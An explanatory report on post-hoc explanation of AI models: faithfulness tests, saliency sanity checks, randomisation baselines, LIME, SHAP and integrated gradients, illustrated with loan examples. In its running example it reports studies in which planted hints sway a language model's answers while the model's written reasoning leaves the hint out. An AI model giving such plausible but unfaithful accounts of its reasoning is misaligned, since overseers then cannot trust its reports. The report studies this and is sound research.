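# The limits of post-hoc explanation for complex AI models as their capabilities grow

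## What post-hoc explanation means

A post-hoc explanation is an account of why a trained AI model behaves as it does, produced after training by a method that played no part in it. People need these explanations because many of the most accurate models are too complicated for even experts to follow. A refused loan applicant wants to know what to change before applying again, a doctor wants to know which symptoms led to a diagnosis, and an engineer wants to know why the model fails on certain cases. The methods range from a score for each item on a form to a chatbot's own description of its reasoning, and researchers disagree about how much any of them reveals.

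### Why visible weights do not explain a model

A trained model is a function that takes an input, such as a loan application, and returns an output, such as an approval or a refusal. In *Explainability of Large Language Models*, Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) write a language model as a function f: X → Y. X is the set of possible prompts, Y is the set of possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and f(x) is the token that the model rates most probable after the prompt x. To produce a whole answer, the model applies f repeatedly, adding each new token to the prompt.

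The numbers that determine f are the model's weights. An automatic procedure adjusts them during training until the outputs fit the examples, and no person chooses any single value. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, uses his co-founder Chris Olah's description of generative AI systems as "grown more than they are built". In ordinary software, by contrast, an engineer wrote every line, as a speaker in a Lawfare interview pointed out, so anyone can step through the code to find out why the program did something.

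Complex AI models are hard to understand even when their developers publish every weight for anyone with enough disk space to download. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested twelve such open-weight models and gives the size of one of them, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, as 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are used to compute any one token. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, suggests a strict test of transparency: a person should be able to take the input and the weights and work through every calculation in reasonable time. At one multiplication a second, a single DeepSeek-R1 token would take more than a thousand years, and the person would end up with only the token the computer had already supplied.

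In a small linear model, each weight has a plain meaning, such as how many points the score changes for each extra thousand of income. A weight deep inside a large network multiplies an intermediate quantity that nobody has a name for. This difficulty comes mostly from size, though, and Lipton does not attribute it to neural networks as such. A long enough list of rules, or a deep enough decision tree, may be less transparent than a compact network.

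Philosophers call an AI application opaque when it is hard to understand why it produces a certain output for a given input. Beisbart (2026) notes in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that even computer scientists struggle to understand this.

### Readable models and added explanations

One response is to build a simpler model that is inherently interpretable, meaning that its designers made sure people can read specified parts of its computation directly and correctly. A short decision tree is the usual example. The other response is to keep the complex model and add an explanation afterwards. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) write that a simple model is its own best explanation, but that a complex one needs a second, simpler "explanation model", which they define as any interpretable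 approximation of the original.

The second route is attractive because it works on any model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which treats the model as a black box: it feeds in many variations of one input, records the outputs and fits a simple model to them. The original model needs no retraining and loses no accuracy. For language models, there is little choice but to take this route. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, prefer interpretable models wherever feasible (one of them, Cynthia Rudin, has called for an end to post-hoc explanation in high-stakes decisions), but they concede that nobody knows how to build a large language model that is interpretable by design. The drawback of a post-hoc explanation is that it is separate from the model and may be wrong. Its faithfulness is how closely it matches what the model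 actually computes.

The two routes are not always distinct. Lipton calls his version of the distinction useful but not absolute, and observes that people explain their decisions although nobody can read their brains. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), which describes IBM's toolkit of explanation methods, presents a harder case. If a bank has kept its past loan officers' written reasons, it can train a model on the decisions and reasons together, and the model will then return a reason with every decision. The model's inner workings are still unreadable, but its reasons are not post-hoc in the strict sense because it learned to produce them during training.

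### Where authors draw the boundary

Usage differs most over whether the term covers research on model internals. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a network's internal activity to work out what procedure its parts carry out. Moshkovitz and colleagues count this work as post-hoc explanation, but Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, divide the field into interpretable models, post-hoc explanation algorithms and mechanistic interpretability. Their theorems concern only the post-hoc explanation algorithms. Atakishiyev and colleagues also distinguish explanations of single outputs from the study of inner workings.

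This matters when reading general conclusions about "post-hoc explanation", because a proof about scores for the columns of a table does not directly apply to research that measures activity inside a network. This report uses the term in the wider sense, which includes such research, because that sense is better suited to a study of limits. Researchers who look inside a network also begin after training, produce an account that is simpler than the model, and have to show that the account is right.

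A chain of thought fits poorly in the wider group of post-hoc explanations, because a language model writes out this reasoning before its answer and training shaped it. It becomes a post-hoc explanation when a reader treats it as an account of why the model gave that answer.

### Local and global, one-shot and interactive

A local explanation explains a model's output on one input, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves in general. In the notation of Günther and colleagues, a local method takes a function f and a point x₀ and returns an explanation E(f, x₀). Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate local explanation with a patient for whom a model predicts flu: sneezing and a headache count towards the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. A symptom that matters a great deal across all patients may have no effect on the prediction for this one, and the reverse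 can also happen.

Different people can need different kinds of explanation for the same model. In a bank example from Arya and colleagues, a loan officer checks whether the model's approval of Alice was well founded, and Bob wants to know why it rejected him and what he could change. Both need local explanations. An executive with little interest in individual cases needs a global explanation to be assured that the model's recommendations generally rest on sensible factors.

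Explanations also differ in what the recipient can do next. A one-shot explanation, which Arya and colleagues call static, is a fixed account that the recipient cannot question or extend. An interactive explanation lets the recipient drill down or ask for another kind of explanation until satisfied. For example, a refusal letter that lists two reasons is a local, one-shot explanation. If the recipient can ask a clerk or chatbot follow-up questions about the refusal, the explanation is still local but becomes interactive. Arya and colleagues built their toolkit around static explanations and noted that most of the literature up to 2019 had also focused on them.

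### Four families of method

The methods fall into four families. Feature attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. Example-based methods explain an output through other cases, either a changed input that would have received a different output (a counterfactual explanation) or the training examples most relevant to the case being explained. A third family examines the network's internal activity, for instance with a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the activity, or with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In self-explanation, the model generates an explanation of its own output in words.

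Researchers and practitioners favour different families of methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 31% dealt with concept-based explanations, which include sparse autoencoders, 19% with mechanistic interpretability, and 18% with feature attribution (a paper could fall into more than one category). The team also asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. About 70% had used feature attribution, and between them these respondents named 16 techniques for it. The sample is small, but it suggests that the older scoring methods are still the ones people use.

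### Two running examples

The first example is a loan model that approves or refuses applicants based on two features, their income and existing debt. The effect of one feature may depend on the other. For example, the model may refuse an applicant with a modest income but approve one with a high income and the same debt. With only two features, the model's entire behaviour can be plotted on a sheet of paper, with income on one axis and debt on the other. Anyone can therefore check an explanation of a single refusal against everything the model does.

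No such sheet exists for a language model, so in the second example the experimenter plants a cause for the model's answer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) uses multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard exam for language models. One asks which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. Given only the question, the model correctly answers Mississippian. When the experimenters add "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is B" before the question, where B is Hohokam, the model switches to Hohokam.

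The reasoning a model writes before its answer may or may not mention the planted hint, which here is that a professor chose Hohokam. One response initially favors Mississippian, then gives the professor's choice as the reason for answering Hohokam. Another associates the Hohokam with temple mounds and maize and never mentions the professor. The second explanation reads well, but it is an incomplete account of why the answer changed because it leaves out the hint.

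When a model switches its answer after a hint, the hint may not be the cause, because models also change their answers by chance or because of small differences in wording. Chua and Evans put that background rate at around 1% to 5%, and studied hints that moved the reasoning models' answers around 10% to 30% of the time, so some switches are accidental but most are not. Young uses the same design with other hints, including a fake metadata tag that contains an answer key and a false reminder that the model picked this answer in an earlier conversation. In all of these experiments, the experimenter knows one real cause of the answer but still can't see the rest of the computation, which limits what a passed test can prove.

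### A short history

Early AI systems drew logical inferences and could explain their results by printing a trace of their steps. According to Gunning and Aha's *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, these traces did not give users the understanding they needed, and the systems were too brittle for the real world. The machine-learning models that replaced them performed far better but left no such trace. In 2016, the explanation method LIME appeared, and DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a programme on explainable AI, which started in May 2017 and ran for four years. The European Union also approved its General Data Protection Regulation in 2016, with effect from 2018. Many readers thought it gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, but Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi disputed this in *Why a Right to Explanation of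 Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME and five other methods share one mathematical form, and proposed SHAP, which scores features by a rule from game theory. These methods were developed mainly for models that sort things into classes or predict a number. Language models changed the task because they produce open-ended text and can offer reasons of their own. The companies that build them also began working on explanation, and by September 2026 every frontier lab had a team trying to figure out what its own AI was doing, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

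### Two claims to test

Critics of post-hoc explanation make two general claims that apply beyond any particular method. The first is that a fixed, one-shot explanation cannot capture reasoning that depends on context. The loan model hints at this problem, since "your debt was too high" is true of one applicant and false of another with the same debt. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect support by citing Hoffman's review of 34 explanation systems from 2019 to 2021. Of the seven kinds of explanation reviewed, interactive ones helped users' understanding most, but designers used them least. This is evidence about what helps people understand, not about whether a fixed explanation can capture a model's reasoning. A fixed explanation can also fail because it is short or false, rather than because it is fixed.

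The second claim is that explanation gets harder as models become more capable. An earlier version comes from the DARPA programme, where Gunning and Aha present a chart that ranks deep learning highest for performance and lowest for explainability, and decision trees the other way round. They label the chart "notional", and it plots no measurements. Günther and colleagues conjecture, more precisely, that a function has useful local explanations at every input only if it is already simple. They prove one form of this conjecture for tabular data. Extending it to a claim about capability requires two more premises, that more capable models compute more complicated functions in the sense the proof requires, and that explanation methods do not improve fast enough to compensate.

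## What it takes for an explanation to be faithful

Testing either claim requires a way to tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model or only reads well. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation.

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, or the reverse. The Hohokam answer that left out the professor's hint was plausible but not faithful. A complete printout of the model's arithmetic would be faithful but would convince nobody. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning.

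Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human opinion, because people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation of it would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users are also weak evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

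Jacovi and Goldberg think researchers should ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or group of inputs, not whether it is faithful. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so a determined critic will always find an input where the two diverge. They left the question of how to measure degrees of faithfulness as a challenge to the field.

### Agreement and validity

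*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines faithfulness more exactly, relative to a set of interventions, which are changes someone could make to the input or to the model's internal activity. The paper comes from Guide Labs, a company that trains language models to be interpretable. Under its definition, an attribution has to meet two conditions to be faithful.

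The first condition is agreement between the predicted and observed changes in the model's output. To test it, someone uses only the attribution scores to predict how much an intervention will change the output, then makes the intervention, runs the model and compares. Agreement requires |Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ, where ℓ is the model's raw score for the output in question, Δℓ is the observed change in that score, Δ̂ℓ is the predicted change, and ξ is a tolerance chosen in advance. The second condition is validity, which requires that training has prepared the model for the altered inputs.

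Suppose the loan model starts every applicant at 60 points and approves anyone with at least 50. If income is below 40,000, it subtracts 2 points for each thousand of debt. Otherwise it ignores debt. An applicant with an income of 30,000 and a debt of 10,000 gets 40 points and is refused. The accompanying explanation gives debt a score of −20 and income a score of 0.

With a tolerance of 5 points, this explanation is faithful for interventions on debt but not for interventions on income. It correctly implies that clearing the debt would add 20 points. But it also implies that a higher income would change nothing, whereas at an income of 45,000 the model stops counting the debt and gives the applicant 60 points, 20 more than the explanation predicts. An applicant about to get such a pay rise would wrongly conclude that it won't affect their score.

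Validity can fail even when agreement is perfect. Suppose another method scores income by setting it to zero and recording how the output changes. Nobody in the training data earned less than 15,000, so training didn't determine the model's output at zero, which happens to be 95 points. By this method, income lowered the applicant's total by 55 points. That score agrees exactly with the intervention because it is the intervention's result, but it doesn't show how the model treats incomes that people have. The bank could fix this by leaving income blank on some training forms, so that the model learns how to treat a blank. Madsen and colleagues do the equivalent for text by masking random tokens during training.

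They argue that the usual post-hoc methods break one condition or the other. Gradients measure the effect of tiny changes, but people usually care about large ones, which threatens agreement. Methods that replace words with zeros or random tokens threaten validity. This diagnosis suits the company, whose own model, Steerling, was trained with masking. It shows that ordinary training doesn't guarantee that both conditions hold, but it doesn't show that every post-hoc explanation fails. Some interventions are harmless on any language model. For example, deleting the Stanford professor's remark leaves an ordinary exam question.

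### Why there is usually no answer key

Checking agreement thoroughly takes a lot of computation. Even a 20-word prompt has about a million possible combinations of deletions, and each needs its own run of the model. Comparing an explanation with the correct one would be quicker, but usually nobody has the correct one. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) points out that researchers who knew which features mattered to a model would not need to estimate their importance.

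For years, developers of saliency maps, which show each pixel's attribution score as brightness, judged them by eye. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, notes that the inventors of SmoothGrad, a popular method, acknowledged relying on visual judgement because they had no ground truth. Researchers can create a ground truth by planting a cause, as in the hint experiments, but Chaszczewicz warns that a method that works on such data may not work on real data. Most evaluations therefore test faithfulness indirectly, by checking for something that should follow from it.

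### Deleting features, with and without retraining

If a feature matters, removing it should change the output. Jacovi and Goldberg describe two versions of this test for text. An evaluator can erase the highest-scoring words and expect the prediction to change, or keep only those words and expect it to stay the same.

Both versions can give wrong results when cues are redundant. A prompt might contain both the professor's remark and a metadata tag pointing to the same wrong answer, either of which would be enough to sway the model. Deleting only one wouldn't change the answer, so both would seem irrelevant in a test that deletes one item at a time.

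Images have a validity problem as well. Hooker and colleagues tested ResNet-50, a standard image classifier that correctly identified 76.68% of photographs in the ImageNet collection. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information had therefore survived, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on images like these.

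Their remedy is a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Use the attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on the altered images and average their accuracy.
4. Compare the result with two controls that ignore the model, a random ranking of pixels and a filter that marks edges.

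Accuracy should fall further when the features removed first come from a better ranking. Hooker and colleagues tested the worst possible ranking on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, by putting the useless features first. Accuracy dropped quickly when they didn't retrain the model, which made the ranking look good, but when they did retrain it, accuracy held steady until all twelve useless features had been removed.

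On three photograph datasets, the standard methods did no better than the random ranking, and often did worse: plain gradients, integrated gradients (which add up gradients on the way from a baseline image to the real one) and Guided Backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative signals). SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of the image, did not help, but two close relatives, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, beat the random ranking by a wide margin.

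How much this counts against gradients is debatable, because the retrained network is a different model from the one being explained and can learn to use pixels that the original ignored. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that redundant pixels can make a good ranking of pixels score badly. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports that the test is persistently biased towards blurry maps. That bias may partly explain how the methods ranked. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two winning methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels. A new network can fill in scattered gaps from the neighbouring pixels. ROAR is better evidence about where the useful information in an image lies than about which pixels the original network used.

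### Randomising weights and labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose the weaker requirement that an explanation of what a model has learned should change when that learning is destroyed.

In their first test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, working back from the output towards the input, and compared the maps for the same image at each stage. For Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier, this took 17 stages. They also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others unchanged. In the second test, they shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a network until it got more than 95% of its training examples right. It could do this only by memorising them, and it did no better than guessing on new images. Its maps should therefore differ from those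 of a network trained on the true labels. They argue that if an explanation stays the same when diagnoses are randomly reassigned to CT scans, it cannot have explained how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

Gradients passed both tests, and so did GradCAM, which produces a coarser map from one of the network's last layers. Guided Backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM failed. Their maps hardly changed even after Adebayo and colleagues randomised every weight, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. Someone who saw a bird's outline highlighted could easily conclude that the network had recognised the bird.

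The results for integrated gradients were mixed and disputed. In an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), the same team had reported that this method's scores also changed little when the network's parameters were randomised. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied that the finding came from ignoring whether each score was positive or negative and from counting black pixels. These pixels make up nearly 80% of a typical handwritten digit image and always score zero when the baseline is a black image, so any two networks would seem to agree on most of the picture. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation between the trained and randomised networks' scores fell to zero.

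*Sanity Checks* confirms the drop in the signed scores but also shows that the bird remains visible in the map through several stages of randomisation. The method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, which leaves an imprint of the image on the map. Most users look at the map rather than the scores, so they may not see that the scores depend on what the network has learned.

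### The dead-salmon argument

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found regions of its brain that appeared to respond. The analysis tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some seemed active by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on AI explanations has the same problem on a larger scale. A "dead salmon" is an explanation produced by a full analysis of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism, typically a network with random weights. The paper collects examples from feature attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders, the search for circuits (small parts of a network that carry out a task) and methods that match a network to a simpler causal model.

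The proposed remedy is a statistical test against explicit alternatives. The researcher makes B randomised copies of the network, applies the same explanation method to each, and counts how many copies score at least as well as the real network. The p-value is (1 + that count)/(B + 1). Twenty copies are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05 if none of them scores as well as the real network.

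One such test used probes to read from the internal activity of BERT, an older language model, whether a film review was positive or negative. The probes did far better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT, although the later layers showed an upward trend. Beating chance is therefore not enough to show that BERT had learned to represent sentiment. The probes could get much of their accuracy from the words of the review, which leave traces in the activity of any network that processes them.

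Even with a comparison to random networks, several incompatible explanations may fit a trained network equally well. The paper describes a toy network in which two internal parts, A and B, each copy the input, and the output switches on if either part does. Turning off B changes nothing, so A alone seems to explain the behaviour, but the same reasoning works for B. The two explanations are equally simple, so preferring the simplest one does not help. Forcing A on while the input is off switches the output on, which rules out the explanation that uses B alone. Forcing B on instead rules out the explanation that uses A alone.

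In a large network, nobody knows in advance which experiments will distinguish between the candidate explanations. One proposal is therefore for researchers to report every explanation that the evidence allows, along with the uncertainty, the alternatives they tested and the scope of the claim. Most current work falls short of this, but parts of it take little compute, since many of the random comparisons need no retraining.

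### What an untrained network already contains

A common reply to the dead fish comparison is that even a network with random weights does something useful with its input, because of its architecture. Adebayo and colleagues made this point themselves in their workshop paper, citing work in which a simple classifier misread only 2% of handwritten digits when it used the activity of an untrained network. We should therefore expect explanations of trained and untrained networks to be somewhat similar, and a method that produces similar explanations may be describing both networks correctly.

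Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images made the problem worse. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so both a trained and an untrained network may reasonably respond to it. They built tasks in which the two networks' responses ought to differ. In one, each image showed an object from each of two groups, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name the object from the first group. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original test, passed this one because it highlighted both objects for an untrained network and only the espresso for the trained one. Plain gradients also passed. Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation must depend on the model, but they doubt that randomisation tests can show which of two methods is better.

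Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, write the network as g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower layers and g the upper ones. If φ does not respond to a patch of lake or grass, no choice of g can make the output depend on it. A faithful map should therefore assign that patch no importance, both before and after randomising g. They also prove that maps of pure noise score close to the best possible result on a standard measure of image similarity, so noisy methods do well on the randomisation test.

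This is a good reason not to require the maps to change completely when only the upper layers are random. It is a weaker defense of Guided Backpropagation on the original images, where the maps stayed the same even after the lower layers were randomized too. Yona and Greenfeld's account explains that case better.

Binder and colleagues also ran a deletion test, without retraining, in which they covered parts of each image with a blurred copy. The three kinds of test give conflicting verdicts on the same methods:

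| Method | Randomised weights (Adebayo and colleagues) | Remove and retrain (Hooker and colleagues) | Blurred regions (Binder and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Pass | No better than random | Worse than Guided Backpropagation |
| Integrated gradients | Signed scores change, picture looks similar | No better than random | Worse than Guided Backpropagation |
| Guided Backpropagation | Fail | No better than random | Best of the three |

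A developer could defend or condemn Guided Backpropagation by choosing which faithfulness test to use. Calling a method "faithful" means little without specifying the test and its interventions.

For language models, an untrained network is a more useful baseline than guessing. *The Dead Salmons* reports an experiment on Pythia-160m, a small language model, using probes that estimate the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The experiment randomised the model's layers but kept its learned embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the network. A probe on the embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. After the random layers, the figure was about 38%. The trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones, though the difference was statistically clear by the end of the network. The trained layers therefore add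 some geographic information, but comparing the probe only with guessing would greatly overstate how much.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that sparse autoencoder features get similar automatic interpretability scores whether the language model is trained or random. A commenter in a forum discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, accepted the result but attributed it to the scoring method. The commenter argued that even a random network yields features that respond to a single token, such as "file", and that these are the easiest for an automatic grader to describe correctly. In a control experiment from Anthropic's 2023 work on sparse autoencoders, also quoted in the thread, researchers could make little sense of a random model's other features. If the commenter is right, a high score may mean only that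 a feature detects a word that was already in the network's input.

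## Scores for input features: gradients, LIME and Shapley values

Faithfulness tests give conflicting results for feature attribution partly because attribution methods compute different quantities. Each method takes a model f and an input x with features x₁, …, x_d, and returns a score φᵢ for every feature. Each defines this score differently, and much more narrowly than "how much the feature mattered", which is how people tend to read it.

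### Gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest score is the gradient, φᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ at the input x, which is the rate at which the output changes when feature i changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. One forward and one backward pass through a neural network give the gradients for all the features at once, so this score also takes the least computation.

A gradient describes only how the output changes very close to the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises steadily from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although x is the function's only input and produced the whole rise in the output. Similarly, the loan explanation that gave income a score of 0 missed the effect of a large pay rise.

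Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′, which stands for the absence of information, to the real input:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the route and 0 for the second half, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the model's output for this input and its output for the baseline. The score for feature i is the part of that difference that builds up through feature i when all the features move together. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations approximate the integral well enough, however many features there are.

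### LIME's weighted local fit

To run LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues first describe the input in terms a person can follow, such as which words a text contains or which patches of an image are visible. The method then has four steps:

1. Make many variations of the input by switching off random words or patches.
2. Run the model on each variation z and record f(z).
3. Weight each variation by its closeness to the original, π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
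4. Find the linear function g, with at most K features, that minimises the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))², where z′ is the list of what is on and off in z.

The coefficients of g are the scores. Each one measures how much the output tends to change, across these weighted variations, when a word or patch is present rather than absent. The computing time depends on the model and the number of variations. With 5,000 variations, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction by a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, but explaining a prediction by a large image classifier took about ten minutes.

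They concede that a model may be so nonlinear, even close to x, that no linear function describes it there. They suggest measuring how well g fits the variations and showing the user that figure. Some behaviour also can't be described by switching parts of the input on or off. If a model labels sepia photographs as retro, a list of important patches doesn't explain why, because every patch is sepia.

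LIME's explanations also depend on chance, since each run draws new variations of the input. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found several sources of uncertainty in them, and Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Current XAI Methods Cannot Satisfy Financial AI Explainability Requirements*, report that LIME's rankings vary significantly between runs on the same input. Drawing more variations reduces this noise, but someone still has to choose σ.

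### Shapley values

SHAP borrows a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The features are the players and the model's output is the winnings. To apply the rule, someone must first decide what the model would output if it knew only some of the features. An ordinary model can't run on half an application form, so the usual solution is to fill in the blanks from other people's forms. For a set S of known features, the interventional value function is

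v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

This means keeping the applicant's own values for the features in S, drawing the rest from the data without regard to the values in S, and averaging the model's output over many such draws. The Shapley value of feature i is then

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)!/d! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The square bracket is the change in the average output when feature i joins the features in S. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly those features come before i in a random order. A Shapley value is therefore how much learning feature i shifts the expected output, averaged over all the orders in which someone could learn the features.

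Shapley's rule is attractive because it is the only one that meets four conditions. The scores must add up to the total change in v, interchangeable features must get equal scores, a feature that never changes v must get zero, and the scores for a sum of two games must be the sums of the separate scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) states and proves this uniqueness theorem. Lundberg and Lee connected the rule to LIME by showing that LIME's regression returns exact Shapley values if one replaces the closeness weights with a particular formula, which puts most weight on variations with nearly all or nearly none of the features switched on.

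The theorem applies only after someone has chosen v, and it does not determine which v to use. Lundberg and Lee defined v differently, as the expected output given the known features, and then assumed that features are independent so that they could compute it. Their definition coincides with the interventional one under that assumption, but the two can differ a great deal when features are dependent.

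### Two banks, one explanation

Suppose a loan application has two features. x₁ is 1 for a high income and 0 for a low one, and x₂ is 1 for low debt and 0 for high debt. Each value is equally common and the features are independent. Two banks approve any application that scores above 0.2. The strict bank scores applications with f = x₁·x₂, and the lenient bank uses g = 0.75x₁ + 0.75x₂ − 0.5.

| Applicant (x₁, x₂) | Strict bank, f | Lenient bank, g |
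|---|---|---|
| High income, low debt (1, 1) | 1, approved | 1, approved |
| High income, high debt (1, 0) | 0, refused | 0.25, approved |
| Low income, low debt (0, 1) | 0, refused | 0.25, approved |
| Low income, high debt (0, 0) | 0, refused | −0.5, refused |

An applicant with a high income and low debt gets a score of 1 from both banks. At the strict bank, the average score over all applicants is 0.25. Among applicants with a high income it is 0.5, because half of them have low debt, and among those who also have low debt, it is 1. If income comes first in the order, it contributes 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, and if it comes second, it contributes 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Income's Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.375, and the same calculation gives 0.375 for debt.

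The lenient bank's average score is also 0.25. When income is known to be high and debt is unknown, it is 0.75 + 0.375 − 0.5 = 0.625, and when both features are known it is again 1. Income and debt each contribute 0.375, whichever comes first.

Both banks therefore send the same letter: the average score is 0.25, your high income added 0.375, your low debt added 0.375, and the total is 1. Every number is correct, but the applicant cannot tell from the letter whether a bank requires both good features or only one. If the applicant runs up a large debt and applies again, the strict bank will refuse and the lenient one will approve. At the strict bank, high income added 0.25 without low debt and 0.5 with it, and averaging over the orders removed that difference.

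The other methods do not reliably expose it either. Integrated gradients, with an average applicant (½, ½) as the baseline, also gives 0.375 for every feature at both banks. If LIME uses all four applicants as its variations, it gives 0.75 for each feature at the lenient bank, whose model is already linear. The strict bank's scores depend on how LIME weights the applicants. They are 0.5 each if all four count equally and approach 1 as the distant ones count for less. If each switched-off feature cuts an applicant's weight to a third, the strict bank's scores are also 0.75 each. The plain gradients do differ, at 1 per feature for the strict bank and 0.75 for the lenient one, but a reader who sees only one bank's scores still can't tell which kind of bank they came from.

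One way to distinguish the two banks is to report a score for the pair of features as well as for each feature, as the Shapley-Taylor index described by Sarpong and Commey does. The strict bank's scores are then 0.25 for income, 0.25 for debt and 0.25 for the combination, while the lenient bank's are 0.375, 0.375 and 0. This works for two features, but with 20 features there are 190 pairs, and some models combine three or more features at a time. Another way is to compute the feature scores for a different applicant. For someone with a high income and high debt, income scores 0.125 at the strict bank and 0.375 at the lenient one.

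Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, concludes that single numbers work best when the relationship is linear and lose much of their value when it is conditional. A user wants to know for whom a feature matters, and in combination with what. Li proposes having language models write that out in sentences, which avoids the limits of a single number but raises the problem of whether the sentences are true. The theorems of Günther and colleagues address how far the limits of single numbers extend beyond toy examples.

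### Choosing what a feature is absent from

Scores also change with the baseline used for comparison. Sarpong and Commey show this with the strict bank's function. Against a baseline of low income and high debt, integrated gradients gives the successful applicant ½ for each feature. Against a baseline of high income and high debt, it gives the same applicant 0 for income and 1 for debt, because only debt now differs from the baseline. They also cite work in which switching from a baseline of zeros to an average baseline reversed the sign of the scores for most features.

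Shapley values also depend on the choice of comparison, though this is easier to overlook because the comparison is with a group of people. Suppose the strict bank compares the successful applicant only with other applicants it approved. All of them have a high income and low debt, so filling in blanks from their forms never changes the output, and both features score 0.

Sarpong and Commey don't consider this a failure, because different baselines correspond to different questions. They fault researchers who don't state the baseline or who present one set of scores as the only correct one. That seems right for researchers. For an applicant, it means that "your debt counted 0.375 in your favour" is incomplete until the bank says whom the applicant is being compared with.

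### Inputs that resemble no real case

Filling in blanks from other people's forms can also break the validity condition for faithfulness, because it creates people who do not exist. To score the age of a 22-year-old applicant, SHAP may combine it with the employment record of a 55-year-old. The model then rates someone who has worked for more years than they have lived, and SHAP averages that output with the rest. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this concern about Shapley values in 2017 and suspected that such inputs could distort the scores. The same problem arises whenever LIME greys out patches of a photograph, and integrated gradients shares it because a half-faded photograph is also unusual.

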